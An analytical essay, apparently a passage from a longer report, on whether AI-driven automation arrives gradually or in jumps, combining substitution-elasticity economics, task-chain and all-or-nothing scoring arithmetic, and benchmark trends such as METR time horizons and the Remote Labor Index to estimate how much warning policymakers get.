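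The sample would have to include tasks that AI already does easily and tasks that seem far beyond it. Benchmark designers usually leave out both because they want tests that separate current models, and this makes the range of difficulty look narrower than it is. Even with a good sample, we would learn little about the tail for some time. The bounded and long-tailed curves in the table differ by only five points after two orders of magnitude, and reweighting the tasks could easily hide that difference. After four orders of magnitude, they differ by 25 points.

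Comparing this year's best model with last year's also mixes up several causes of improvement, since the newer model usually has better training data as well as more compute. A developer could separate these causes by training a series of models that differ only in scale and testing them all on the same tasks. It could then keep scale fixed and vary how many records of a particular job, such as auditing, each model learns from. This second experiment would estimate *η* for auditing. Testing the same models on tax advice would show how much the auditing data help with a related job.

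## Does partial automation pay before the last task is automated?

A wide gap between easy and hard tasks changes the course of takeoff only if AI that can do some of the tasks is already useful. When AI can do half of all tasks, output might be six times as high or hardly higher, depending on how much the automated tasks rely on the others. The two views also disagree about how useful partial automation is. Someone who expects the remaining human tasks to limit output can accept that AI's abilities improve smoothly and still predict a threshold in their value.

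### Complements and substitutes

Two tasks are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, as when a bank's customers use an app and stop visiting the branch. They are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable. Scans and examinations are extreme complements at a clinic that needs one of each for every patient. If AI provides unlimited scans, the clinic still can't treat more patients, because it can't do more examinations. But if it had as many radiographers as examiners, retraining the radiographers to do examinations would let it treat twice as many patients.

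Economists usually describe the cases in between with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). *GATE*, for example, calculates labour input, *W*, by raising the work *x* done on each task to the power *ρ*, averaging the results and raising that average to the power 1/*ρ*. The further *ρ* falls below zero, the more *W* depends on the task with the least work done. Many papers instead use the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), which is below 1 for complements. GATE's default *ρ* of −0.65 corresponds to a *σ* of about 0.6.

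### The gain from unlimited AI labour

Suppose people start with one unit of work on every task, so that *W* is 1. AI then takes over a fraction *f* of the tasks and does unlimited amounts of each. Because *ρ* is negative, a huge *x* raised to the power *ρ* is almost zero, so the automated tasks count as almost zero in the average. They no longer hold anything back, but doing even more of them adds nothing. If people do *x* units of work on each remaining task, then

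$$W=\left[(1-f)\,x^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}=(1-f)^{1/\rho}\,x$$

If nobody can change tasks, *x* stays at 1. If the displaced workers spread themselves evenly over the remaining tasks, *x* rises to 1/(1 − *f*). The two results are

$$W_{\text{stay}}=(1-f)^{1/\rho},\qquad W_{\text{move}}=(1-f)^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

These formulas ignore everything except labour. Output rises less if the stock of ordinary capital stays fixed. The table uses GATE's defaults.

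| Tasks automated | Labour input, workers move | Labour input, workers stay | Output with fixed capital, workers move | Output with fixed capital, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.8x | 1.4x |
| 50% | 5.8x | 2.9x | 3.1x | 2x |
| 90% | 345x | 35x | 45x | 10x |

Partial automation brings gains in every cell, which is partly why GATE's simulated economy takes off so early. But most of the gain comes late. If workers move, automating the first half of the tasks multiplies labour input by 5.8, and automating the next 40% multiplies it by another 59.

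With perfect complements, as in the clinic, *ρ* falls towards minus infinity and 1/*ρ* approaches zero. If workers can't move, the multiplier is then (1 − *f*)^0, which is 1 for every *f* below 100%. AI could progress smoothly from 10% to 99% of tasks without raising output, which would then jump when automating the last task removed the limit completely. This result requires both perfect complements and immobile workers. If workers can move, even perfect complements give a multiplier of 1/(1 − *f*), or 2 at the halfway point and 10 at 90%. That is the low end of Davidson's range for the same gain, and a *ρ* of −0.5 would give his high end.

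The multipliers are very sensitive to *ρ*, which users of *GATE* can set from −5 to −0.2. With half the tasks automated, labour input could be 1.15 times its starting level if *ρ* is −5 and workers do not move between tasks, or 64 times if *ρ* is −0.2 and they do.

AI labour is also never literally unlimited. At GATE's 2025 prices and without better software, the chips to replace one person would cost about a tenth of a cent for the easiest task, $30 for one halfway along the scale and $1 million for the hardest. AI labour would be effectively unlimited for the easy tasks, but the cost of running AI on the hardest ones would matter for some time after it became able to do them.

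### The economists' case for weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2017 paper. They found that growth could in principle become explosive if machines did all the work of producing both goods and ideas. Until then, the tasks that are hardest to improve limit how fast the economy grows.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) have since tried to measure how strong this effect is. They call tasks that limit output in this way "weak links" and set *σ* at 0.3, which makes *ρ* about −2.3. They rely on studies of how easily firms can replace labour with capital. One review of those studies finds an average estimate of 0.3, and more recent papers put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for tasks must be lower than these estimates, because the studies also pick up firms changing which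 tasks they give to machines. If they are right, GATE's default is probably too optimistic, since it rests on similar estimates.

Their other evidence is that the share of US business income that pays for computing has stayed small, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. That share rose only from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3%. When tasks are complements, this is what should happen to a task that machines do ever more cheaply.

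Jones and Tonetti then ask how much infinite productivity in some tasks would add to output if nothing else changed. They find that it would add less than 1% if the tasks were software, which is about 2% of US output, and just under 20% if they were all the cognitive work that a remote worker could do, which they take to be a third of output. These results count against treating the drop-in remote worker as the decisive milestone. People would still have to do the physical work, so many tasks would remain after the last remote task was automated.

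However, the calculation leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and were worth as much there, the same equation would give a gain of nearly 50%. The effect of moving grows as automation spreads. With 95% of tasks infinitely automated, output is 3.6 times as high if people stay where they are, but 72 times as high if everyone moves into the last 5%.

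Jones and Tonetti also find that automating a task adds nothing by itself. A firm switches from a person to a machine when the two cost the same, so its costs don't change at that point. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and people barely do. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. That figure depends on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines were doing in each decade. If automation actually proceeded at half the pace those estimates indicate, the evidence that machines improve much faster than people at their respective tasks almost disappears.

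A new AI system may not fit the smooth case, because it may already be far cheaper than a person when it first becomes good enough to do a task. If so, firms gain at once.

### How fast the human tasks run out

Growth can rise several-fold long before the last task is automated, even when the least productive tasks strongly limit output. When Jones and Tonetti project past automation forward, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. In that second scenario, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks must always stay with people.

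In this kind of model, growth depends heavily on how fast the set of human tasks shrinks. With *σ* at 0.3, unlimited AI labour and workers who can move, the formula above gives:

| Share of remaining human tasks that AI takes over each year | Growth in labour input per year |
|---|---|
| 2%, roughly the pace in US business since 1950 | 3% |
| 4%, roughly the pace in the computer industry | 6% |
| 20% | 38% |

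Someone who expects AI to take over a fifth of the remaining tasks every year can therefore accept the economists' weak links and still predict explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on how AI affects research, reports a similar result from a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor likewise attributes much of the disagreement with Charles Jones to timing. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in a later version of Jones's work.

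Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, whereas companies have good reason to aim their research at the bottlenecks. In the data-driven model of Farboodi and colleagues, complementary tasks do end up with a balanced supply of data, so no task falls far behind for lack of it. Coey would also add digital workers and AI that improves AI to the model, and doubts that decades of past data can show how AI changes research. Digital workers would relieve only the bottlenecks they can work on, so adding them is mostly the same as assuming faster automation. The objection about where companies aim their research is more independent of that assumption, because it gives a reason for the hardest tasks to be automated sooner than past trends suggest.

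Dangers could arrive quickly even if output grew slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that when a chain is as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link does great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to output but still help someone attack the financial system.

### Barnett's estimate for remote work

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI on automating remote work, Matthew Barnett reached a much larger figure than Jones and Tonetti did. He used GPT-4o to classify the tasks in the US government's occupational database, and it labeled 34% of them as doable remotely. All five of the most important tasks were labeled remote in only 13% of occupations. AI that could do every remote task would therefore affect many jobs but fully automate few of them.

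Barnett treated the economy as a CES combination of remote and in-person work. He multiplied the amount of remote labour by 100 to 1,000 and assumed that half of the displaced workers would move to in-person tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, US output roughly doubles. It can't grow much further because, with *ρ* at −1, the formula for complements gives a limit of 1/0.66, or 1.5 times today's output, and the workers who move raise that limit to 1.9. With an elasticity of 10, which Barnett thinks is more likely, remote work can replace most in-person work, there is no limit, and output grows more than tenfold. Spread over a decade, that increase would mean growth of more than 25% a year.

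When a sector becomes much more productive, its share of the economy can shrink or grow. Farming became so productive that it shrank from most of the economy to 1 or 2% of US output. British textiles also became far more productive during the Industrial Revolution, but their share of the economy grew.

Barnett's main evidence for a high elasticity is the Covid-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work, yet output fell by only 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that drop came from millions of people who stopped working. He also cites a review of studies on how easily skilled workers replace unskilled ones, which suggests an elasticity of around 4 after correcting for publication bias. His low figure of 0.5 comes from research on food and other goods.

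The pandemic is weak evidence on this question. The tasks that went online were those best suited to it, so we can infer little from their success about wiring a house or caring for a patient. Government spending also supported output, and Barnett acknowledges that official statistics may have missed a fall in quality, for instance when doctors saw patients by video.

An elasticity measured for small changes may not hold after a thousandfold increase in remote labour. The first additional remote workers replace whatever is easiest to replace, such as visits to a bank branch. Once that is done, most of the remaining work needs someone on site, and the elasticity falls. A two-industry economy can start with Barnett's 34% share and an elasticity of about 10, yet level off at little more than twice its original output.

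His low case isn't a firm lower bound either. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output in his model levels off at about 1.5 times today's level. Weighting by wages raises the limit, because remote jobs pay more than average. Using remote work's 46% share of wages from Dingel and Neiman's study raises the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 from 1.5 to 1.9, even if no workers move. The disagreement about elasticity matters far more than the one about shares, since an elasticity above 1 removes the limit on output.

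### O-ring jobs

Bottlenecks also exist inside a single job. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer described production in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product. He named the idea after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies it to jobs that AI can partly do.

In their model, which Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains step by step, the output of a job is the quality of each task multiplied together. A worker with *h* hours and *n* tasks gives each task *h*/*n* hours, and quality is proportional to time, with *a* as the worker's productivity. If software does *k* of the tasks at quality *θ*, the worker can give more time to the others:

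$$\text{before: }\left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^{n}\qquad\text{after: }\theta^{k}\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

Partial automation can produce more than full automation. Suppose a job has four tasks, output is the product of their qualities, and a worker who spends two hours on each achieves a quality of 1. If software matches that quality on two tasks, the worker can spend four hours on each of the others. Their quality doubles, so output rises from 1 to 4. Software half as good would leave output at 1. Automating a third task at the original quality keeps output at 4, because the worker now spends all eight hours on the last task and raises its quality to 4. Automating the fourth returns output to 1, although the firm no longer pays a wage.

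The example probably exaggerates, because quality rarely keeps rising in proportion to time. A lawyer who spends four times as long on a contract seldom writes one four times as good. But the mechanism is plausible, and is a small-scale version of workers moving to the remaining tasks. People can shift their hours within a job much more easily than an accountant can become an electrician, so the "workers move" formula fits a single job better than the whole economy.

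The extra output is worth something only if customers want it. Imas imagines ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, the firm needs one worker. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans applies the same caution to Amodei's remark in May 2026 that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Lawyers might use the time they save to give better advice, or there might be fewer lawyers.

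The O-ring model can also produce thresholds. Gans and Goldfarb find that automation may be worthwhile only if firms automate several tasks together, even if the technology improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the return on automating the next. Imas points to installation costs as another reason. If connecting AI to a task costs $10 million, a firm gains much more when that task is the only one left to automate, because it saves the whole wage. Jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul trucking, could therefore disappear before jobs that score higher on measures of exposure to AI.

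One of Imas's readers concluded that white-collar workers would become more and more valuable until they suddenly stopped being valuable. This is Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom" applied to one occupation. The pattern requires AI to be expensive to install compared with the benefit of helping the worker. When AI is cheap to install, as coding assistants are, firms have little reason to wait until it can do the last task.

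### Chains of tasks

A person who hands a task to AI usually has to check the result, and checking can use up most of the time saved. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when AI does several steps in a row and a person checks only the final result. For example, AI might find the data, analyse them and draft a report, and a data scientist would check only the report.

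Suppose a job has three steps: fetching data, cleaning them and writing a summary. Each check takes ten minutes, a failed check means starting again, and AI's running time is negligible. AI succeeds 95% of the time at fetching and writing but only 80% of the time at cleaning. A person can do the cleaning in eight minutes.

| Who cleans the data | Checks | Expected human time |
|---|---|---|
| Person | One after fetching, one after writing | 29 minutes |
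| AI, as part of a chain | One at the end | 14 minutes |

If the cleaning were the only step, a person should do it, because checking AI's attempts would take 12.5 minutes on average. But when AI does the steps before and after, giving the cleaning to a person splits the chain of AI steps and adds a check. Firms may therefore automate a step that people do better, simply because AI does the steps on either side.

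The same arithmetic produces thresholds. For a ten-step job in which AI succeeds at each step 70% of the time, checking every step takes 143 minutes, while checking only at the end takes about 354 because the chain fails so often. At 95% reliability, checking every step takes 105 minutes and checking only at the end takes 17. The improvement cuts the time by only about a quarter for a firm that checks every step, but it makes a single final check the faster method. A firm could also check after every few steps, which would break the change into several smaller jumps. Demirer and colleagues find that improvements in AI can have little effect for a while and then change the whole arrangement of work at once.

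Chains also mean that two jobs with the same *f*, the fraction of tasks AI can do, can gain very different amounts from automation. Suppose AI can do five of the ten steps in each job. If the five steps are consecutive, one check may cover them all. If they alternate with human steps, the firm needs five checks.

Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns by combining ratings of what AI can do with data on how people use Anthropic's models. AI does consecutive steps more often than expected by chance, and it is more likely to do a particular kind of step when it also does the neighbouring ones. People use AI for fewer steps in workflows where the steps suited to it are scattered. For most occupations, a language model had to supply the order of the tasks, but the results also hold for business processes whose order practitioners had documented. The evidence is correlational, and a firm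 with well-organised digital records might use AI for neighbouring steps even if checking the output took no effort.

Under some further assumptions, the firms in this model add up to an ordinary CES economy. If many firms cross their thresholds at different times, the combined effect can therefore look like gradual automation in national statistics.

### When computing power is the bottleneck

AI research benefits from partial automation earlier than the wider economy does, partly because people can change tasks easily. For example, an engineer who no longer writes code can design experiments. But a shortage of chips for experiments, which the AI Futures Model includes, changes at what stage of automation the gains come.

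Suppose labour and experiment compute each account for half of the cost of research, and that GATE's *ρ* of −0.65 applies both between labour and compute and between research tasks. Suppose also that AI labour is unlimited on the tasks it can do, and that researchers move freely to the rest.

| Research tasks AI can do | Speed-up if only labour matters | Speed-up with a fixed supply of chips |
|---|---|---|
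| 30% | 2.5x | 1.5x |
| 50% | 5.8x | 1.9x |
| 90% | 345x | 2.8x |
| 100% | Unlimited | 2.9x |

With a fixed supply of chips, AI that can do half the tasks already provides almost half of the possible gain. Automating the last tenth of tasks adds hardly anything, so a company that automated its last research task would notice little change in speed. Work that AI can't do is the bottleneck early on, but the shortage of chips becomes the bottleneck well before full automation.

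The ceiling exists only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1. Cotra's square-root rule assumes it is exactly 1. Under that rule, a hundredfold increase in labour would make research ten times as fast on the same chips, more labour would keep speeding it up without limit, and the last few tasks would matter a great deal. AI that chooses experiments better than human experts, as the best models did in TasteVal, also gets more out of each chip. But automated researchers run on chips too, which leaves fewer for experiments.

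*Bridging Distant Ideas* summarises Benjamin Jones's more general argument that any research step that is hard to speed up will limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas. Judging by METR's assessment of Anthropic, that limit has not prevented early gains in AI research.

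## Do abilities arrive in jumps or across the board?

The value of partial automation matters less if AI goes from failing at most work to succeeding at it within a few months. Researchers have looked for such jumps in workers' ratings of single tasks, in whole freelance projects, and in the length of software tasks that AI can handle. The results look very different, partly because each measure defines success differently.

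### Waves and tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two patterns of AI progress. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, while its success rate on much shorter and much longer tasks hardly changes. In a rising tide, it gets somewhat better at tasks of every length at once.

Researchers at MIT FutureTech took 6,648 text-based tasks from the US government's occupational database and collected up to two realistic examples of each. For each example, five language models from a set of 41 wrote answers. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers reached that level, and 27% were better than an average worker's.

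What separates the two patterns is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta\log_{10}T$$

where *p* is the chance of a usable answer and *T* is the time the task takes a person. The left side, called the log-odds, is zero when *p* is 50%. They found a slope *β* of −0.27, so making a task ten times as long lowers success from 60% to about 53%. They also fitted the curve to software and research tasks from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). There the slope was −1.08, which means a fall from 60% to 34%.

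To see the slope's effect, suppose one model succeeds at half of all ten-hour tasks and its successor at half of all hundred-hour tasks.

| Slope | One-hour tasks | Ten-hour tasks | Hundred-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 (MIT study) | 57% → 63% | 50% → 57% | 43% → 50% |
| −1.08 (METR's 2025 data) | 75% → 90% | 50% → 75% | 25% → 50% |
| −5 (an invented crashing wave) | 99% → nearly 100% | 50% → 99% | 1% → 50% |

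Even METR's data show a much flatter curve than the invented wave. But the curve may look flatter than it should because it pools weak and strong models, and the curve for each model can be steeper than the pooled one.

The difference between the two real slopes is hard to explain away. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks only changes its slope to −0.99, and errors in the workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large to account for the rest. Mertens and colleagues suspect that the kind of task matters more. A manager can often use a memo with one weak paragraph, but one wrong line may stop a program from running.

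### A slow rise that reaches most tasks together

In the second quarter of 2024, the best models produced usable answers to about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they did so for more than 70%. Newer models had improved by about the same amount at every task length, but larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks. This difference fits poorly with takeoff models based on effective compute, which treat a larger training run and better methods as interchangeable, although model size is only one part of a training run.

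If the trend continues, AI will have success rates of 88% to 97% on most tasks in the study by 2030, depending on their length. It will give answers better than an average worker's 78% to 91% of the time. Mertens and colleagues call these projections an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. That label now looks doubtful, since METR found that Anthropic's models began improving almost twice as fast in October 2025, just after the study's data end.

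A rising tide can still produce something like a threshold. Suppose employers won't hand over a task until AI gets it right 95% of the time. In the study, the length of task AI could do at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Five days is about ten doublings of six minutes, so six-minute tasks and five-day tasks would reach 95% only about 2.3 years apart. With the four-month doubling time in METR's software data, they would be about 3.4 years apart.

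The flat curve therefore brings the dates for short and long tasks closer together. It also means a longer wait for high success rates, because going from 60% to 95% would take six or seven years at the study's pace. Differences between kinds of work spread the dates out again. The success rate was 50% for legal tasks and 69% for written tasks in installation and repair, a gap equal to about two years of progress.

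The study's 2.7-month doubling time can make progress look faster than it was, because on a nearly flat curve, a tiny increase in success moves the point where the curve crosses 60% far to the right. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

### What a single answer leaves out

Each example in the study included all the information needed, and the models had to answer within 700 words. A five-day assignment that fits this format has probably lost much of what makes it take five days, such as finding the right files and asking colleagues what they meant. Removing those parts could make long tasks look almost as easy as short ones. Mertens and colleagues reply that a word limit should hurt long tasks most and so make the curve steeper, and that most answers were well under the limit, but they don't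 address the effect of supplying the information.

The sample also excludes purely physical work and any task where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could not save at least 10% of the time. The workers rated only AI's answers, so nobody knows what share of a competent colleague's work they would have accepted.

In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray quotes Mertens's warning that the success rates don't measure the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today. Suppose an employee handles 40 written assignments a month. At 88% success, AI would produce about five unusable answers, and at 97% about one. A firm might accept one bad answer if someone could spot it easily, but not if each answer went straight to a patient or a court.

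The study is good evidence that AI has been improving at many kinds of written work together, without a sudden breakthrough at one task length, but it is weak evidence about when AI could replace a worker. For example, the tasks supplied all the context, so they did not require continual learning. If AI lacks an ability like that, it could remain unable to do whole jobs even while its ratings kept rising.

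### Finished freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests something closer to what a customer would pay for. According to The Decoder, it has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good, and an almost finished project counts as a failure.

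When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

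The record rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month over roughly the first eight months, then by about 5 points a month over the next five, which looks like a jump. Some of the gain may come from the supporting software the Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5, which was better than what earlier models had. The scoring rule could also make fairly steady progress look like a sudden rise.

### Ten steps, all of them right

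Suppose a project has ten steps, the AI has the same chance of getting each one right, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing is then the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

| Success at each step | Projects finished |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 98% | 82% |

If an AI's success rate at each step of a ten-step project rises from 70% to 80%, the share of projects it finishes rises by only 8 percentage points, while a rise from 90% to 98% adds 47. A customer who can use only complete projects would see a large change in value from the second improvement, even though the AI had improved only a little at each step. But for someone who can find and repair one bad step, the AI was already doing nine-tenths of the work at 90%.

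Running the calculation backwards gives success rates of 69%, 83% and 92% at each step for the three Remote Labor Index records. The rate rose 14 percentage points in the first eight months and just over 8 in the next five, or about 1.7 points a month in both periods, so the apparent acceleration disappears on this measure. There is still some acceleration if progress is measured by the implied error rate, which nearly halved over the first eight months and then halved again in about five.

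There is also a limit to how abrupt all-or-nothing scoring can make progress look. If a project has *n* steps and the AI fails at each with a small probability *q*, then

$$\text{projects finished}=(1-q)^n\approx e^{-nq}$$

Raising the share of projects finished from 10% to 90% requires *nq* to fall from 2.3 to about 0.1, which takes roughly four and a half halvings of the error rate, whatever the project's length. Making a project ten times as long delays the rise by 3.3 halvings but doesn't make it steeper. If errors halve every four months, the rise takes a year and a half, and if they halve every year, it takes four and a half. The scoring rule alone can produce an S-shaped curve but not a step.

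An AI that learned to notice its own mistakes could improve much more suddenly. Suppose it gets each step right 90% of the time, catches every failure and retries once with the same chance of success. It would then get 99% of steps right, and the share of ten-step projects it finished would rise from 35% to 90%, even though its success rate on first attempts hadn't changed.

Real failures aren't spread as evenly as in this example. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test with 122 professional tasks, reports both a pass rate and an average score that gives partial credit. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of tasks with an average score of 77.4%. If each task had ten independent steps and the model had a 77.4% chance of getting each one right, it would have passed only about 8% of tasks. Its failures seem to cluster, with some tasks done perfectly and others badly.

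If failures in the Remote Labor Index cluster in the same way, the scoring rule explains less of the recent rise than the ten-step calculation suggests, and the underlying ability must have improved faster. Partial scores for the same projects over time would show how much faster.

The index is the most direct of these measures for a freelancer, because it compares AI's work with whole projects that somebody paid for. It can't show whether an AI could hold a job, because a freelance brief is written for an outsider, while an employee has to remember earlier work and decide what to do next. The average also doesn't show how successes are spread across projects. A rate of 41% could mean that AI can do almost every project of some kinds and none of others, or that it has a 41% chance with each. In the first case, AI has crossed several thresholds for particular kinds of freelancer. In the second,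 it may not have crossed any, because every customer would still need someone to check the work.

### The length of software tasks

METR's time-horizon measurements provide some evidence on whether failures cluster in particular tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert that long. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could learn not to give AI the tasks it always fails, but would have to check its work on those with mixed results.

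Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, which counts against large jumps in software ability, but the measurements are too noisy to rule out small ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a rise from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would have been a little under 8 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result is compatible with steady growth, hardly any growth or a very large jump.

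Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. It estimated how hard each task was for AI, based on which systems succeeded, and compared that with how long the task took people. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. An AI that improved at a constant rate would seem to leap through the first range and then slow down.

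The long-run trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Systematic errors as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

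METR has also been running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version of the suite METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or longer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called this suite nearly saturated soon afterwards, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones and, according to Newsroom America, found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

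### Twenty-seven hours or twelve minutes

The measures diverge widely when greater reliability is required. Naam estimates from general benchmark scores that the best model on 1 September 2026 had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. He calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap is partly because the companies were using other models, but it remains large when he compares like with like.

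The MIT study found a similarly short horizon. The longest tasks its models could do with 80% success never exceeded about five minutes. Yet in late 2025 the same models succeeded at more than 70% of tasks that take an hour and a half. Because success falls so slowly as tasks get longer, requiring ten more percentage points of reliability shortens the longest feasible task at least 18-fold. A horizon of five or twelve minutes can therefore make AI seem less capable than it is, since it may still succeed at most tasks that are many times longer.

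The 26.7-hour figure is at least as misleading about jobs. METR's software tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The experts whose times were used were also new to the problem, so an eight-hour task may take much less time for an employee who already knows the code. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If they differ by a factor of a thousand and all double every four months, AI would reach a given horizon more than three years later in its weakest kind of work than in its strongest. METR's measure can track AI's progress on well-specified software work, but no particular number of hours marks the point where AI can replace a worker.

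A more direct approach is to give AI an employer's real work and judge it by that employer's standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, did this with six models and tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. Fable 5.2, which matched paid freelancers on two projects in five, was among the models that fell short.

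A verdict like this also hides gradual progress, since it can stay at "no" while the work improves from useless to nearly acceptable. METR's test of how well models design new AI evaluations recorded more of the intermediate stages. Newsroom America reports that the best models' work was "clearly below the bar" a year ago and that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar", although METR's staff have yet to find an AI-designed evaluation useful.

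## How much warning each model gives, and what could trigger a response

Warning time is the period between a signal that people could act on and the arrival of the capability it warns of. Part of it passes before outsiders can see the signal, part before they accept what it means, and part while they prepare a response. METR's verdict on AI-designed evaluations moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline" in about a year. That year is useful only to people who learn of the change and believe it while they still have time to act.

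### How delays use up the warning

Write *W* for the warning time, *v* for the delay until outsiders can see the signal, *a* for the delay until they accept it and *r* for the time a response takes. The response is ready before the capability arrives only if

$$v+a+r\le W$$

The toy calculation of the compute gap supplies a value for *W*. If the signal appears when AI can do a fraction *f* of tasks, and the gap is Δ orders of magnitude, the warning time in years is

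$$W=\frac{\Delta}{2}\ln\frac{3}{1+2f}$$

The table shows how many months remain before AI can do all tasks, with and without a reporting delay of six months.

| AI's share of tasks at the signal | Gap of 4 orders, no delay | Gap of 4 orders, 6-month delay | Gap of 1 order, no delay | Gap of 1 order, 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| 20% | 18 | 12 | 5 | Too late by 1 |
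| 50% | 10 | 4 | 2 | Too late by 4 |
| 80% | 3 | Too late by 3 | 1 | Too late by 5 |

With the wide gap, outsiders see a signal at 20% about 12 months before AI can do everything. With the narrow gap, they see it more than a month afterward. Even with the wide gap, AI's share has doubled to 40% by the time the 20% figure appears. If officials then need three months to accept the figure and a year to act on it, they finish almost three months too late. In this toy model, the gap must be at least 2.6 orders of magnitude for delays totaling a year to end in time, and at least 3.9 for delays totaling 18 months.

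Six months is not an especially pessimistic guess. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published scores for three unreleased models, the oldest from August, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The public therefore learned of the August model's capabilities at least three months late.

Even people with inside access can be slow to accept that a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI research. If the July models had already crossed it, Anthropic took almost four months to recognize this. At the current growth rate of 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, effective compute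 grows about 3.5-fold in that time.

Governments can take longer to respond than any warning period in the table. In 2022 the US Congress passed a law that requires companies to report serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Four years later, "reportable incident" still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

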